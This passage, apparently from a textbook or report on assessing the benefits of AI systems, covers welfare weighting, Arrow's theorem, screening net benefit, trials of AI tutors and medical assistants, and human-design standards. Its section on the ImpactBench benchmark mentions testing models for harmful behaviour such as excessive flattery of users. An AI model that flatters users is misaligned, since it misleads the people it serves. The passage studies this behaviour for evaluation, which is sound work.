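Here $N$ is the number of people affected, $u_i$ is the well-being of person $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the assessor gives to that person's well-being. Leaving someone out of the calculation is the same as giving their well-being a weight of zero.

In the earlier example of the block of flats, suppose ten tenants each rate their comfort from 0 to 10. An efficient controller gives nine of them a comfort of 8 and leaves the corner tenant at 2, while an even controller gives all ten a comfort of 7. With equal weights, the efficient controller has the higher total, 74 to 70. If the corner tenant has weight $w$ and everyone else has weight 1, the efficient controller has the higher total only when $72+2w>63+7w$, or $w<1.8$.

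An assessor can give one tenant extra weight without favouritism if the weight depends on how badly off people are and not on who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* surveys principles of this kind. Under the *priority view*, an extra unit of well-being counts for more the less a person has, so the assessor adds up the square roots or logarithms of people's well-being scores instead of the scores themselves. Under *maximin*, a stricter rule, only the worst-off person's score counts.

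| Rule | Efficient controller | Even controller |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | **74** | 70 |
| Corner tenant counts double | 76 | **77** |
| Sum of square roots | **26.9** | 26.5 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 19.41 | **19.46** |
| Worst-off tenant only | 2 | **7** |

Two assessors who agree that the worse-off deserve priority can therefore still choose different controllers if they disagree about how much priority to give. Another approach, the *sufficiency view*, gives priority only to people below some threshold. If that threshold is a comfort of 5, only the corner tenant gets priority.

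Economists can use the same reasoning to measure the loss from inequality. Under the logarithmic rule, the efficient controller's result is as good as giving everyone a comfort of 6.96. The actual average is 7.4, so the assessor would accept losing about 6 per cent of total comfort to make everyone equally comfortable. This method works best when applied directly to well-being. If applied to income or temperature, it would treat equal shares as ideal, even though a frail tenant may need a warmer flat than a healthy one to be equally comfortable.

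This arithmetic shows an assessor what each rule commits them to, which is worth knowing before they choose a controller, but it cannot determine which rule to adopt.

### Measuring well-being directly

An assessor can measure benefit by how people's lives are going instead of by prices. IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard, takes this approach. According to ISO/IEC's summary, its domains include satisfaction with life, emotions, psychological well-being, community, culture, education, the economy, the environment, health, human settlement and work. These measures can capture a loss of community or skill that is not reflected in anyone's spending.

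Keeping the domains separate avoids having to put a price on friendship, but it can hide whether the same people are worse off in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people and two attributes, which could be health and income. In one society, Ann scores 1 on both and Bob scores 2 on both. In another, Ann scores 1 on health and 2 on income, while Bob scores 2 on health and 1 on income. Average health and average income are 1.5 in both societies, so a system that moved people from the second society to the first would leave the averages unchanged, even though Ann would now have worse health and a lower income than Bob.

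To detect the change, the assessor has to combine each person's scores before comparing people, which again raises the problem of finding a common unit. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If income can make up for poor health, the first society is more unequal. If nothing can make up for a low score, each person is only as well off as their worst attribute, so one person is badly off in the first society and two are in the second.

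### When people can only rank the options

An assessor who doubts that one tenant's rating of 7 means the same as another's might ask the tenants only to rank the options. Suppose three tenants are choosing between controllers X, Y and Z. From best to worst, one ranks them XYZ, another YZX, and the third ZXY. Two tenants prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever controller the landlord installs, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

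Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble does not lie with majority voting alone. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking and meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
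- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the social ranking.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of X against Y depends only on how people rank those two.

No procedure meets all five, but the theorem doesn't show that every social judgement is arbitrary. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as whether to install a particular controller. It also assumes that rankings are the only information available. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, so his framework leaves out the fact that one tenant is freezing under controller X while the others barely notice the difference.

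Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out is to allow richer information than rankings, including comparisons between people. These comparisons can be fairly modest. An assessor who wants to add up well-being must be able to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and one who wants to help the worst-off must be able to identify them. Such judgements are fallible, but doctors make them every day when they see the most urgent patients first.

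The cycle in the three tenants' rankings can also appear among kinds of benefit. If a committee ranks three AI systems separately on functional, environmental and cultural benefit, it may find that every system loses to another on two of the three components. A committee that refuses to compare the components has only these rankings to work with. It can still reject a system that comes last on all three, but to decide anything further it has to say something about how much each component matters.

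### A screening example

Medical statisticians have a concise way to make such a judgement explicit. Suppose 1,000 people have a screening test for a cancer that 100 of them have. Tool A finds 80 of the cancers and raises 180 false alarms, so it is right about 80 ill people and 720 healthy ones, an accuracy of 80 per cent. Tool B finds 70 cancers and raises 60 false alarms, so it is right about 70 ill people and 840 healthy ones, an accuracy of 91 per cent. Telling everyone they were healthy would be 90 per cent accurate, so judged by accuracy alone, doing nothing would be better than using tool A.

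*Net benefit* sets the cancers found against the false alarms:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

$TP$ is the number of true positives (ill people the tool flags), $FP$ is the number of false positives (healthy people it flags), and $n$ is the number of people tested. The *threshold probability* $p$ is the lowest risk of cancer at which a doctor and patient would want a biopsy. As with the tumour classifier, choosing a threshold sets how bad one error is compared with the other. A needless biopsy counts $p/(1-p)$ times as much as a cancer found, so multiplying $FP$ by this fraction gives the equivalent number of true positives.

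*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the weight $p/(1-p)$ to an exchange rate between currencies. If $p$ is 10 per cent, the rate is 1/9, and missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Tool A then has a net benefit of $0.08-0.18/9=0.060$, and tool B has $0.07-0.06/9=0.063$. If $p$ is 5 per cent, missing a cancer is nineteen times as bad, the same ratio as in the earlier tumour example, and tool A has the higher net benefit.

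| Threshold probability $p$ | A missed cancer is as bad as | Tool A | Tool B | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 needless biopsies | 0.076 | 0.069 | **0.082** |
| 5% | 19 needless biopsies | **0.071** | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 needless biopsies | 0.060 | **0.063** | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4 needless biopsies | 0.035 | **0.055** | −0.125 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person tested. A net benefit of 0.063 is equivalent to finding 63 cancers among 1,000 people with no false positives. Giving nobody a biopsy has a net benefit of zero.

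The reversal occurs because tool A finds ten more cancers than tool B but raises 120 more false alarms, or twelve for each extra cancer. Tool A is the better choice for anyone who would accept more than twelve needless biopsies to find one more cancer, and tool B for anyone who would accept fewer. The tools tie at a threshold of 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent. More data about the tools would make the figure of twelve more precise but could not establish whether twelve is too many.

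The formula also shows that ranking tools by accuracy means counting the two errors as equally bad. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the exchange rate is 1, so net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by $n$. Tool A's net benefit is −0.10 and tool B's is 0.01. Adding 0.90, the share of people who are healthy, gives their accuracies of 0.80 and 0.91.

The value judgement need not be exact. Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might hold, and choosing a tool that has the highest net benefit across that range. Prostate biopsies are painful and can cause serious infection, but they think it unreasonable to require a risk above 20 per cent before agreeing to one. A patient with school-age children may want a biopsy at a much lower risk than an older patient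 who dislikes invasive procedures. If everyone's threshold lies between 8 and 20 per cent, tool B is the better choice for all of them. If thresholds run from 5 to 10 per cent, the better tool depends on the patient's threshold, so a health service that buys one tool for everyone has to favour some patients' preferences over others', preferably after consulting the public.

Net benefit can reveal a fault that some statistical scores miss. One common score, the area under the curve, measures how reliably a tool gives ill people higher predicted risks than healthy people. Dividing every predicted risk by ten doesn't change that order, so the score stays the same, but a patient whose real risk is 40 per cent would see a figure of 4 per cent and might refuse a biopsy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists a measure of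 clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the few that developers should always report.

The formula still ignores any harm from the screening test itself unless the assessor subtracts it. Suppose tool B needed a procedure so unpleasant that doctors would put at most 200 people through it to find one cancer, even if its results were always correct. Under the method Vickers and colleagues describe, the tool's net benefit would drop by 1/200, or 0.005. At the 10 per cent threshold, that would leave it at 0.058, behind tool A.

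The formula also does not show who bears the errors. The 120 extra people who receive false alarms from tool A do not benefit from the ten cancers it finds, just as the family downwind gains little from cheaper electricity. But nobody knows before the screening which group they will be in, so each person might reasonably accept the risk of a false alarm for the chance of an early diagnosis, whereas the family already knows it lives downwind. If tool A's false alarms fell mostly on one ethnic group, that group's position would be closer to the family's, and an assessor would need to calculate its net benefit separately.

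### Harms that no total should outweigh

A hospital might find more cancers if its software could search everyone's private messages for mentions of symptoms. Everyone would lose some privacy, and a few people would live longer. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in health outweighs the loss, whatever finite weight the assessor gives to privacy. People who believe in a right to privacy object to weighing it at all.

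ISO/IEC suggests assigning a "high or prohibitive cost" to certain negative impacts so that they cancel out the benefits. If the cost is high but finite, a system with enough users could still produce enough small benefits to exceed it. Assigning an infinite cost to a death would prevent hospitals from installing almost any medical software, because nearly all of it has some tiny chance of contributing to a death, and a tiny chance multiplied by an infinite cost is still infinite.

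The alternative is to keep such harms out of the sum and treat them as limits, as engineers often do with safety. The assessor discards every system that breaks a limit, then picks the remaining system with the highest $W$. For accidental harms, the limit has to be a probability, and whoever sets it accepts that some harm will occur. For acts the operator controls, such as reading people's messages without consent, the limit can be absolute.

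## What trials with real users show

Researchers who calculate the net benefit of a screening tool assume that flagged patients get a biopsy and the rest do not. In a real clinic, a doctor may overrule a correct alarm, or look less carefully because the tool is also in use. Researchers have to give a system to some people, withhold it from others and compare the outcomes to find out what it does for them.

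### How to test a system with people

In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers decide at random who gets the system, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Education trials often randomise whole classes instead of individual pupils, because classmates share a teacher and talk to each other, but this requires more pupils for the same precision. Trials can also randomise the professionals who use the system. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a trial of live AI suggestions for online tutors, randomised the tutors, so a child might have an assisted tutor in one session and an unassisted one in the next.

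The choice of comparison matters just as much. Let $H$, $A$ and $T$ be the performance of people alone, the system alone and the two together. Then $T-H$ is how much the system helps its users, and $T-\max(H,A)$ is positive only if the pair outperforms the better of the two. Suppose radiologists diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly, a classifier 90 per cent, and radiologists using the classifier 86 per cent. The radiologists gain six percentage points from using the classifier, but the pair is still four points less accurate than the classifier alone. A hospital that needs a radiologist's signature on every diagnosis should therefore buy the classifier, but the decision is harder for one that could legally run it alone.

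Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) sort tests into three tiers in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. Tests of the model alone are fast and cheap, and they screen for basic capability. Tests with simulated users, usually played by another model, cost more and help developers improve a design quickly. Trials with real participants are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues reserve them mainly for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably show less bias, tiredness and emotion than real people do.

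They also sketch a trial for software development. It would compare four ways of fixing real faults in open-source projects: a programmer alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. The researchers would record how many faults each group fixed, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Participants would also solve separate problems without help before and after the trial, to show whether they had learned anything.

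Most trials measure much less than that, and even a randomised trial can give an uncertain result. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that an AI tutor raised English pupils' science scores by about a third of a standard deviation, a large effect for a school programme. But many pupils dropped out, the follow-up was short, and the test followed the same curriculum as the tutor and was not independently standardised. The paper describes the result as a "provisional causal signal".

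### Medical advice that works until someone asks for it

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used all three tiers on the same ten medical scenarios, after doctors had agreed on the right answers. Working alone, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, randomly assigning each person to use either one of the models or whatever source they would normally turn to. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

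The models still had the medical knowledge, but users often left out important symptoms and often failed to pick out the right condition when a model suggested it among several. In the middle tier of testing, simulated patients did better than real ones and their results did not predict where real people would fail, so that tier would have given false reassurance.

The participants were imagining an illness, and people in actual pain might describe their symptoms in more or less detail. The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old. Newer models may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out, but higher scores on medical questions would not show this, because the older models already scored well on those questions.

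In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its MAI-DxO system with a group of generalist doctors on simulated cases in which both could question the patient and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for doctors who could consult reference material. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors 47 per cent.

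The study measures $A$ and $H$ and finds a very large gap between them, but it doesn't measure $T$. In the simulated cases, the system could also get findings on request, which a frightened patient may not provide. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the system can reason from good information to a diagnosis, but a trial in hospitals is needed to test whether patients recover sooner when the hospital uses it.

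### AI tutors

More trials have been run in schools than in any other setting, and their results are mixed. The table lists four from 2026, with effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 SD moves the same pupil to about the 36th.

| Trial | What the AI group used | What the other group had | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
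|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low | Practice software with an AI tutor | Usual remedial lessons | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Google and Fab AI | Gemini in about half of maths lessons | Usual maths lessons | Independent maths test | +0.26 |
| Liu and colleagues | A tutor built into university courses | Sections of the same course without it | Final grades | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by each instructor | Classes that had not yet started | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |

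Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran the longest of these trials, reported in *One Click Away*, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in their daily remedial maths sessions. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other year groups continued as usual, often with other practice software that had no conversational AI.

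The gain was small, and the tutor may not have caused it. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI imply about the same improvement per hour of practice, although that comparison is not randomised. The way pupils used Khanmigo may explain this. Message logs from the second year show that almost every pupil (96 per cent) tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, meaning as a good tutor. Use was also low in another study, reported by LA School Report, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, when schools expected two half-hour sessions.

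In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the Tennessee trial's figure of 0.14 standard deviations (SD), the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The trial's lower figures include pupils who left the remedial programme as their maths improved. Both are legitimate, but a district deciding whether to buy the software should expect an effect nearer the lower figures, because some of its pupils will also stop using it. The programme costs roughly $15 per pupil a year. The best one-to-one human tutoring produces a third of an SD or more, but often costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000, each tenth of an SD costs about $900 with a human tutor and about $20 with the software. Cheap practice software can therefore be good value even if its AI features contribute little.

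Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Teachers in half the classrooms built about half of their maths lessons around a version of Google's Gemini that guides pupils towards an answer. In these lessons, they introduced the topic, had pairs of pupils work with Gemini on a shared device and then led a discussion. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

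The gain of 0.258 SD is the *intention-to-treat* effect, which counts every pupil in the assigned classrooms, however little they used Gemini. In all, 69 per cent of pupils reached the planned 12 hours. Google and Fab AI estimate that reaching it was worth 0.380 SD. The simplest version of that calculation divides the overall effect by the share who complied:

$$\frac{0.258}{0.69}\approx 0.37.$$

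The division is valid only if Gemini had no effect on pupils who fell short of 12 hours, which is unlikely for a pupil who reached 11. The intention-to-treat figure does not depend on this assumption, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

Google also describes the gain, equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile, as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This conversion implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year, so a modest improvement in scores equals more than a year of learning.

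According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the same teachers taught the classes with and without Gemini, so the Gemini classes did not have better teachers, though a teacher could have carried ideas from one class to the other. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices, pair work and extra lesson planning that came with it. Pupils who were already strong at maths gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation a pupil was ahead at the start. The programme is therefore worth less under a social welfare function that favours the worst-off than the average gain suggests.

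Two university trials from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, instead invited instructors to design their own tools, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated clients. Chance decided which classes started at once and which waited a term. The researchers compared how much exam results changed from earlier years in each group:

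$$\text{effect}=(\text{AI classes now}-\text{before})-(\text{waiting classes now}-\text{before}).$$

Subtracting the change in the waiting classes removes the effect of anything that influenced all classes, such as students' growing use of chatbots on their own. Supervised exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers analysed class averages and by 0.32 standard deviations when they analysed individual students.

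Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier negative studies to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not randomly assign some instructors a standard tool for comparison. They also left ten class-terms out of the exam analysis because students could have used AI during the assessments. The exclusion makes sense, since a student with a chatbot can score well without learning, but it was not in the plan they registered before the trial.

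In the same trial, course ratings did not rise along with exam scores. The estimated change was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance. In a separate survey, students who said the AI had improved their course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1. Whether a university saw a benefit would therefore have depended on whether it looked at course ratings or asked students about the AI itself.

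The evidence is also mixed for developers' common assumption that a good tutor should withhold answers. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary pupils (nearly a thousand, according to the education magazine Tech & Learning) an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered only hints, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised marks in practice sessions by 48 per cent, but pupils who had used it then did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam without it. The hint-only version did not cause this drop.

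Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD overall, and students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read the textbook alone first. This result differs from the previous trial's, but so did the restrictions, since that trial limited the tutor's answers and this one delayed access to it. One possible explanation, which neither trial tested, is that students with a strong reason to learn use a freely available tutor well, while pupils who want to finish an exercise use it only for that.

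Researchers can isolate the effect of AI by keeping everything else the same. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in the Tennessee district to use the same practice software with or without AI support. Pupils with AI answered more accurately but worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

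*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 expert programmers who knew their software projects well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but the tasks on which they could use it took 19 per cent longer. Afterwards they still thought it had made them 20 per cent faster.

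The slowdown applied to a small group of experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported a newer experiment with better tools. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both ranges of uncertainty included a slight slowdown. METR considered even these figures unreliable, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had kept tasks out of the experiment that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the experiment would have underestimated its benefit.

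After the update, there is no reason to cite the 19 per cent figure as a fact about AI in general. The programmers' misjudgement is the more lasting finding, because it is relevant to every survey that asks people how much time a tool saves them. The update also shows that once people depend on a tool, few will volunteer for a trial group that has to work without it, and those who do may not be typical.

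### Skills that fade

A trial can detect a loss of skill only if it measures performance without the system, as the Turkish exam did by having pupils work without the chatbot. For experienced professionals, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

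A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, since a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, which was below the earlier rate without it. This hints at such a change, although the loss of skill may instead have been too great for the software to make up for. The study is a good reason to run a trial that regularly tests doctors with the software off.

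How much a lost skill matters depends on when people will need it. A doctor who sometimes examines patients without the software needs to keep the skill, as does anyone whose job is to catch the software's mistakes. If the software were always available and reliable, the loss would harm patients less, though the doctor might still mind it, as Cooley's lathe operators did.

### Should AI be built to help people or to work alone?

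Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In the notation used earlier, $T-H$ was positive and $T-\max(H,A)$ was negative.

The results depended on whether people or the system did better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 SD. When the system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 SD. This is probably because people who know more than a system can tell when to overrule it, while people who know less overrule it when it is right or defer to it when it is wrong. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks, but only about a tenth of the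 results came from creative work.

Most of those experiments presented a person with a system's answer to accept or reject. Newer work examines how people and systems divide the work. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which a language model either wrote a draft or commented on a person's draft. Comments helped non-experts get closer to experts' quality, while drafts made experts' work worse. They also cite Woelfle and colleagues, who found that people and AI appraising medical evidence together reached 89 to 96 per cent accuracy on systematic reviews, better than either alone. Combining people and AI can therefore work when the task suits it. But systems have become much stronger, and if MAI-DxO's lead over doctors holds in practice, medicine will have more tasks of the kind where Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made results worse.

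Kulveit and colleagues object to building AI towards that outcome. They argue that benchmarks influence what researchers build, and that a benchmark in which AI competes against a person rewards AI that can work without one. Economists generally expect technology that complements workers to raise productivity and create new tasks, and technology that substitutes for them to lower some wages and increase inequality. Researchers who rank AI by whether it beats people would then produce more substitutes than society wants. They would also neglect abilities that matter only when AI works with people, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty.

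Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where it links benchmarks to jobs. A model that can fix a software fault alone can also fix it for a programmer who has asked for help, and employers decide which of these uses to pay for. Kulveit and colleagues do not show that a different benchmark would change employers' decisions. They cite Anthropic's classification of how people use its models, in which the share of tasks that augment people's work rose from 47 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent while most benchmarks still tested models alone. That is one company's measure over a short time, but under their argument the share should have fallen. Their case that current tests ignore useful abilities is stronger, since a benchmark that never lets a model ask a question cannot measure how well it asks them.

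The public sometimes needs automation. In a clinic with no radiologist, patients may get no diagnosis unless a classifier works alone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own, but point out that it shares the road with human drivers and depends on people who monitor it. For pedestrians, the car's safety matters more than whether its passenger feels like a partner in the driving. A fair comparison of automated and human driving would still count the income that taxi drivers lose, which a crash rate leaves out.

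Helping a professional does not always help the people they serve. FutureEd, an education policy think tank, describes a randomised trial in which teachers got an AI assistant for work such as lesson plans and feedback. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers had been weaker to begin with also scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, thinks teachers may have used AI "as a crutch". In the *Tutor CoPilot* trial, by contrast, live suggestions to tutors raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors' pupils gained most. The results may differ because CoPilot advised tutors during conversations they still had to conduct, while the assistant could take over work that had made teachers think about their lessons.

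Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, presents that trial as evidence that AI can extend teachers' reach without replacing them. The trial shows that teachers and Gemini together did better than teachers alone. No group learned from Gemini alone, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain depended on the teacher. Including an AI-only group in trials would help to settle these disputes task by task, provided researchers also measured results for pupils or patients and recorded what happened to the workers.

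### Benchmarks of effects on people

Trials with real users take months, and developers release new models faster than that. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker test that uses simulated users. Its 809 criteria are drawn from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Of the criteria, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery.

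For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user in a conversation of up to six turns and tried to make the tested model fail. For example, a student with a deadline might keep demanding a finished essay. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the conversation and judged whether the behaviour described in the criterion had occurred. The tested model passed if a helpful behaviour was present or a harmful one was absent. With six conversations per criterion for each of ten models, the 809 criteria produced 48,540 conversations.

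The models passed 68.7 per cent of tests for helpful behaviour and 53.1 per cent of tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. They did worst on learning and skill development, passing 45.9 and 16.3 per cent respectively. Pass rates varied much more between models for avoiding harm (29.8 to 68.4 per cent) than for being helpful (59.2 to 75.1 per cent). This difference is useful to anyone choosing between models, but an overall score would hide it.

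The simulated users were trying to provoke the behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in everyday use. The judge was also one of the ten models tested, and it and another GPT-5.6 model took the top two places on both measures. The scoring may have been biased towards them, and a judge from outside the ten would remove that doubt. On one benchmark, about AI intruding on people's planning, every model failed every test for avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the criteria before attributing the failures to the models.

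They also asked 19 outside experts to review a sample. The AI judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3 per cent of cases. Since a judge would sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, and that the judge closed two-thirds of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The experts agreed less with each other. On the four criteria that several of them rated, pairs of experts reached the same verdict between 44 and 73 per cent of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model had supported a student's learning step by step.

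Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge had recognised the behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that ImpactBench measures behavioural proxies and that passing a test of support for agency does not show that users become more autonomous. Nobody has yet shown that ImpactBench scores predict what happens to real users. Researchers could randomly assign students to models with high or low scores for supporting learning, then test the students without AI. Similar trials could check the scores for emotional dependence, since experiments on attachment to chatbots already follow real users.

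The tutor trials suggest how such a prediction might fail. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, which ImpactBench would count as helpful, yet pupils in Tennessee probably learned about as much with it as they would have from the same software without it. A simulated student always answers the tutor's next question, whereas the typical real pupil sent the tutor no messages on most practice days.

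## How people's needs become design requirements

Trials with real users come late, after designers have decided what a system does. If pupils rarely write to an AI tutor, its designers would do better to learn that from a rough prototype than from two school years of message logs. Standards for human-centred design describe how to study people's needs first, turn them into requirements that a team can test, and keep checking the system after launch.

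Suppose a government office installs a system that compares housing benefit applications with tax records and automatically refuses those it classifies as ineligible. A claimant tells the designers, "I must be able to challenge a wrong refusal." This example and its figures below are illustrative, but *What do public think about AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), a review of research on public attitudes, found concern about AI in decisions that affect people's lives, such as eligibility for welfare benefits.

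### From a need to a requirement

The standard numbered ISO 9241-210, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), sets out the basic cycle. ISO reviewed it in 2025 and left it unchanged. It has six principles:

- The team bases the design on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
- The team evaluates designs from the user's perspective and improves them in response.
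- The team repeats the steps until it reaches the outcome it wants.
- The design covers the whole user experience, including what people expect beforehand and feel afterwards.
- The team combines several disciplines and perspectives.

The cycle has four activities. The last column of the table applies them to the benefits office.

| Activity | What it produces | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
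| Understand the context of use | Profiles of user groups, accounts of how people do the task now | Many claimants have only a phone, and some move so often that letters reach them late |
| Specify requirements | A list of needs and the requirements derived from them | A refused claimant can, without help, see the facts behind the refusal, dispute any of them, and get a new decision from a person within ten working days |
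| Produce designs | Scenarios, rough and detailed prototypes, a finished interface | A refusal notice that lists each deciding fact next to a button, a phone number and a tear-off slip for disputing it |
| Evaluate designs | Usability tests, field reports, surveys, long-term monitoring | Staged refusals with planted errors before launch, random rechecks afterwards |

The claimant's own words are too vague to serve as a requirement, because the office could satisfy them with a form that nobody can find. Each part of the derived requirement rules out a way of complying that wouldn't help the claimant. "Without help" excludes a process that only a lawyer could follow, and the time limit excludes one that ends after the eviction.

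Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults, gives some support to the demand that a person make the decision. Only 5 per cent were open to AI deciding a health insurance claim alone, and another 38 per cent would accept it if a human did a final review. But 46 per cent did not want AI to decide such claims at all. If claimants felt the same way about benefits, a good way to challenge decisions would not meet the largest group's objection.

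ISO requires repetition because many needs emerge only when people react to a possible solution. In a first round of tests, claimants might understand the notice but not respond because they fear that a dispute would stop their other payments. Nobody would have mentioned this fear in the interviews, because the notice did not exist yet. The team would then add a requirement that other payments continue during a dispute, and test again.

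### Values that a user interview can miss

An interview about a form is unlikely to reveal how automatic refusals would affect a whole town, or the caseworkers. In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing such effects, which became an international standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the method. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

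The team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions drawn from moral philosophy. Which values would the system help or harm if many people used it? How would it affect their character in the long run? Which principles does the team think are important enough to preserve in society? For the benefits office, answers to the first question might include rent arrears and savings of public money. Answers to the second might include caseworkers losing the habit of judging a case, and answers to the third might include the principle that nobody should lose their income without a hearing.

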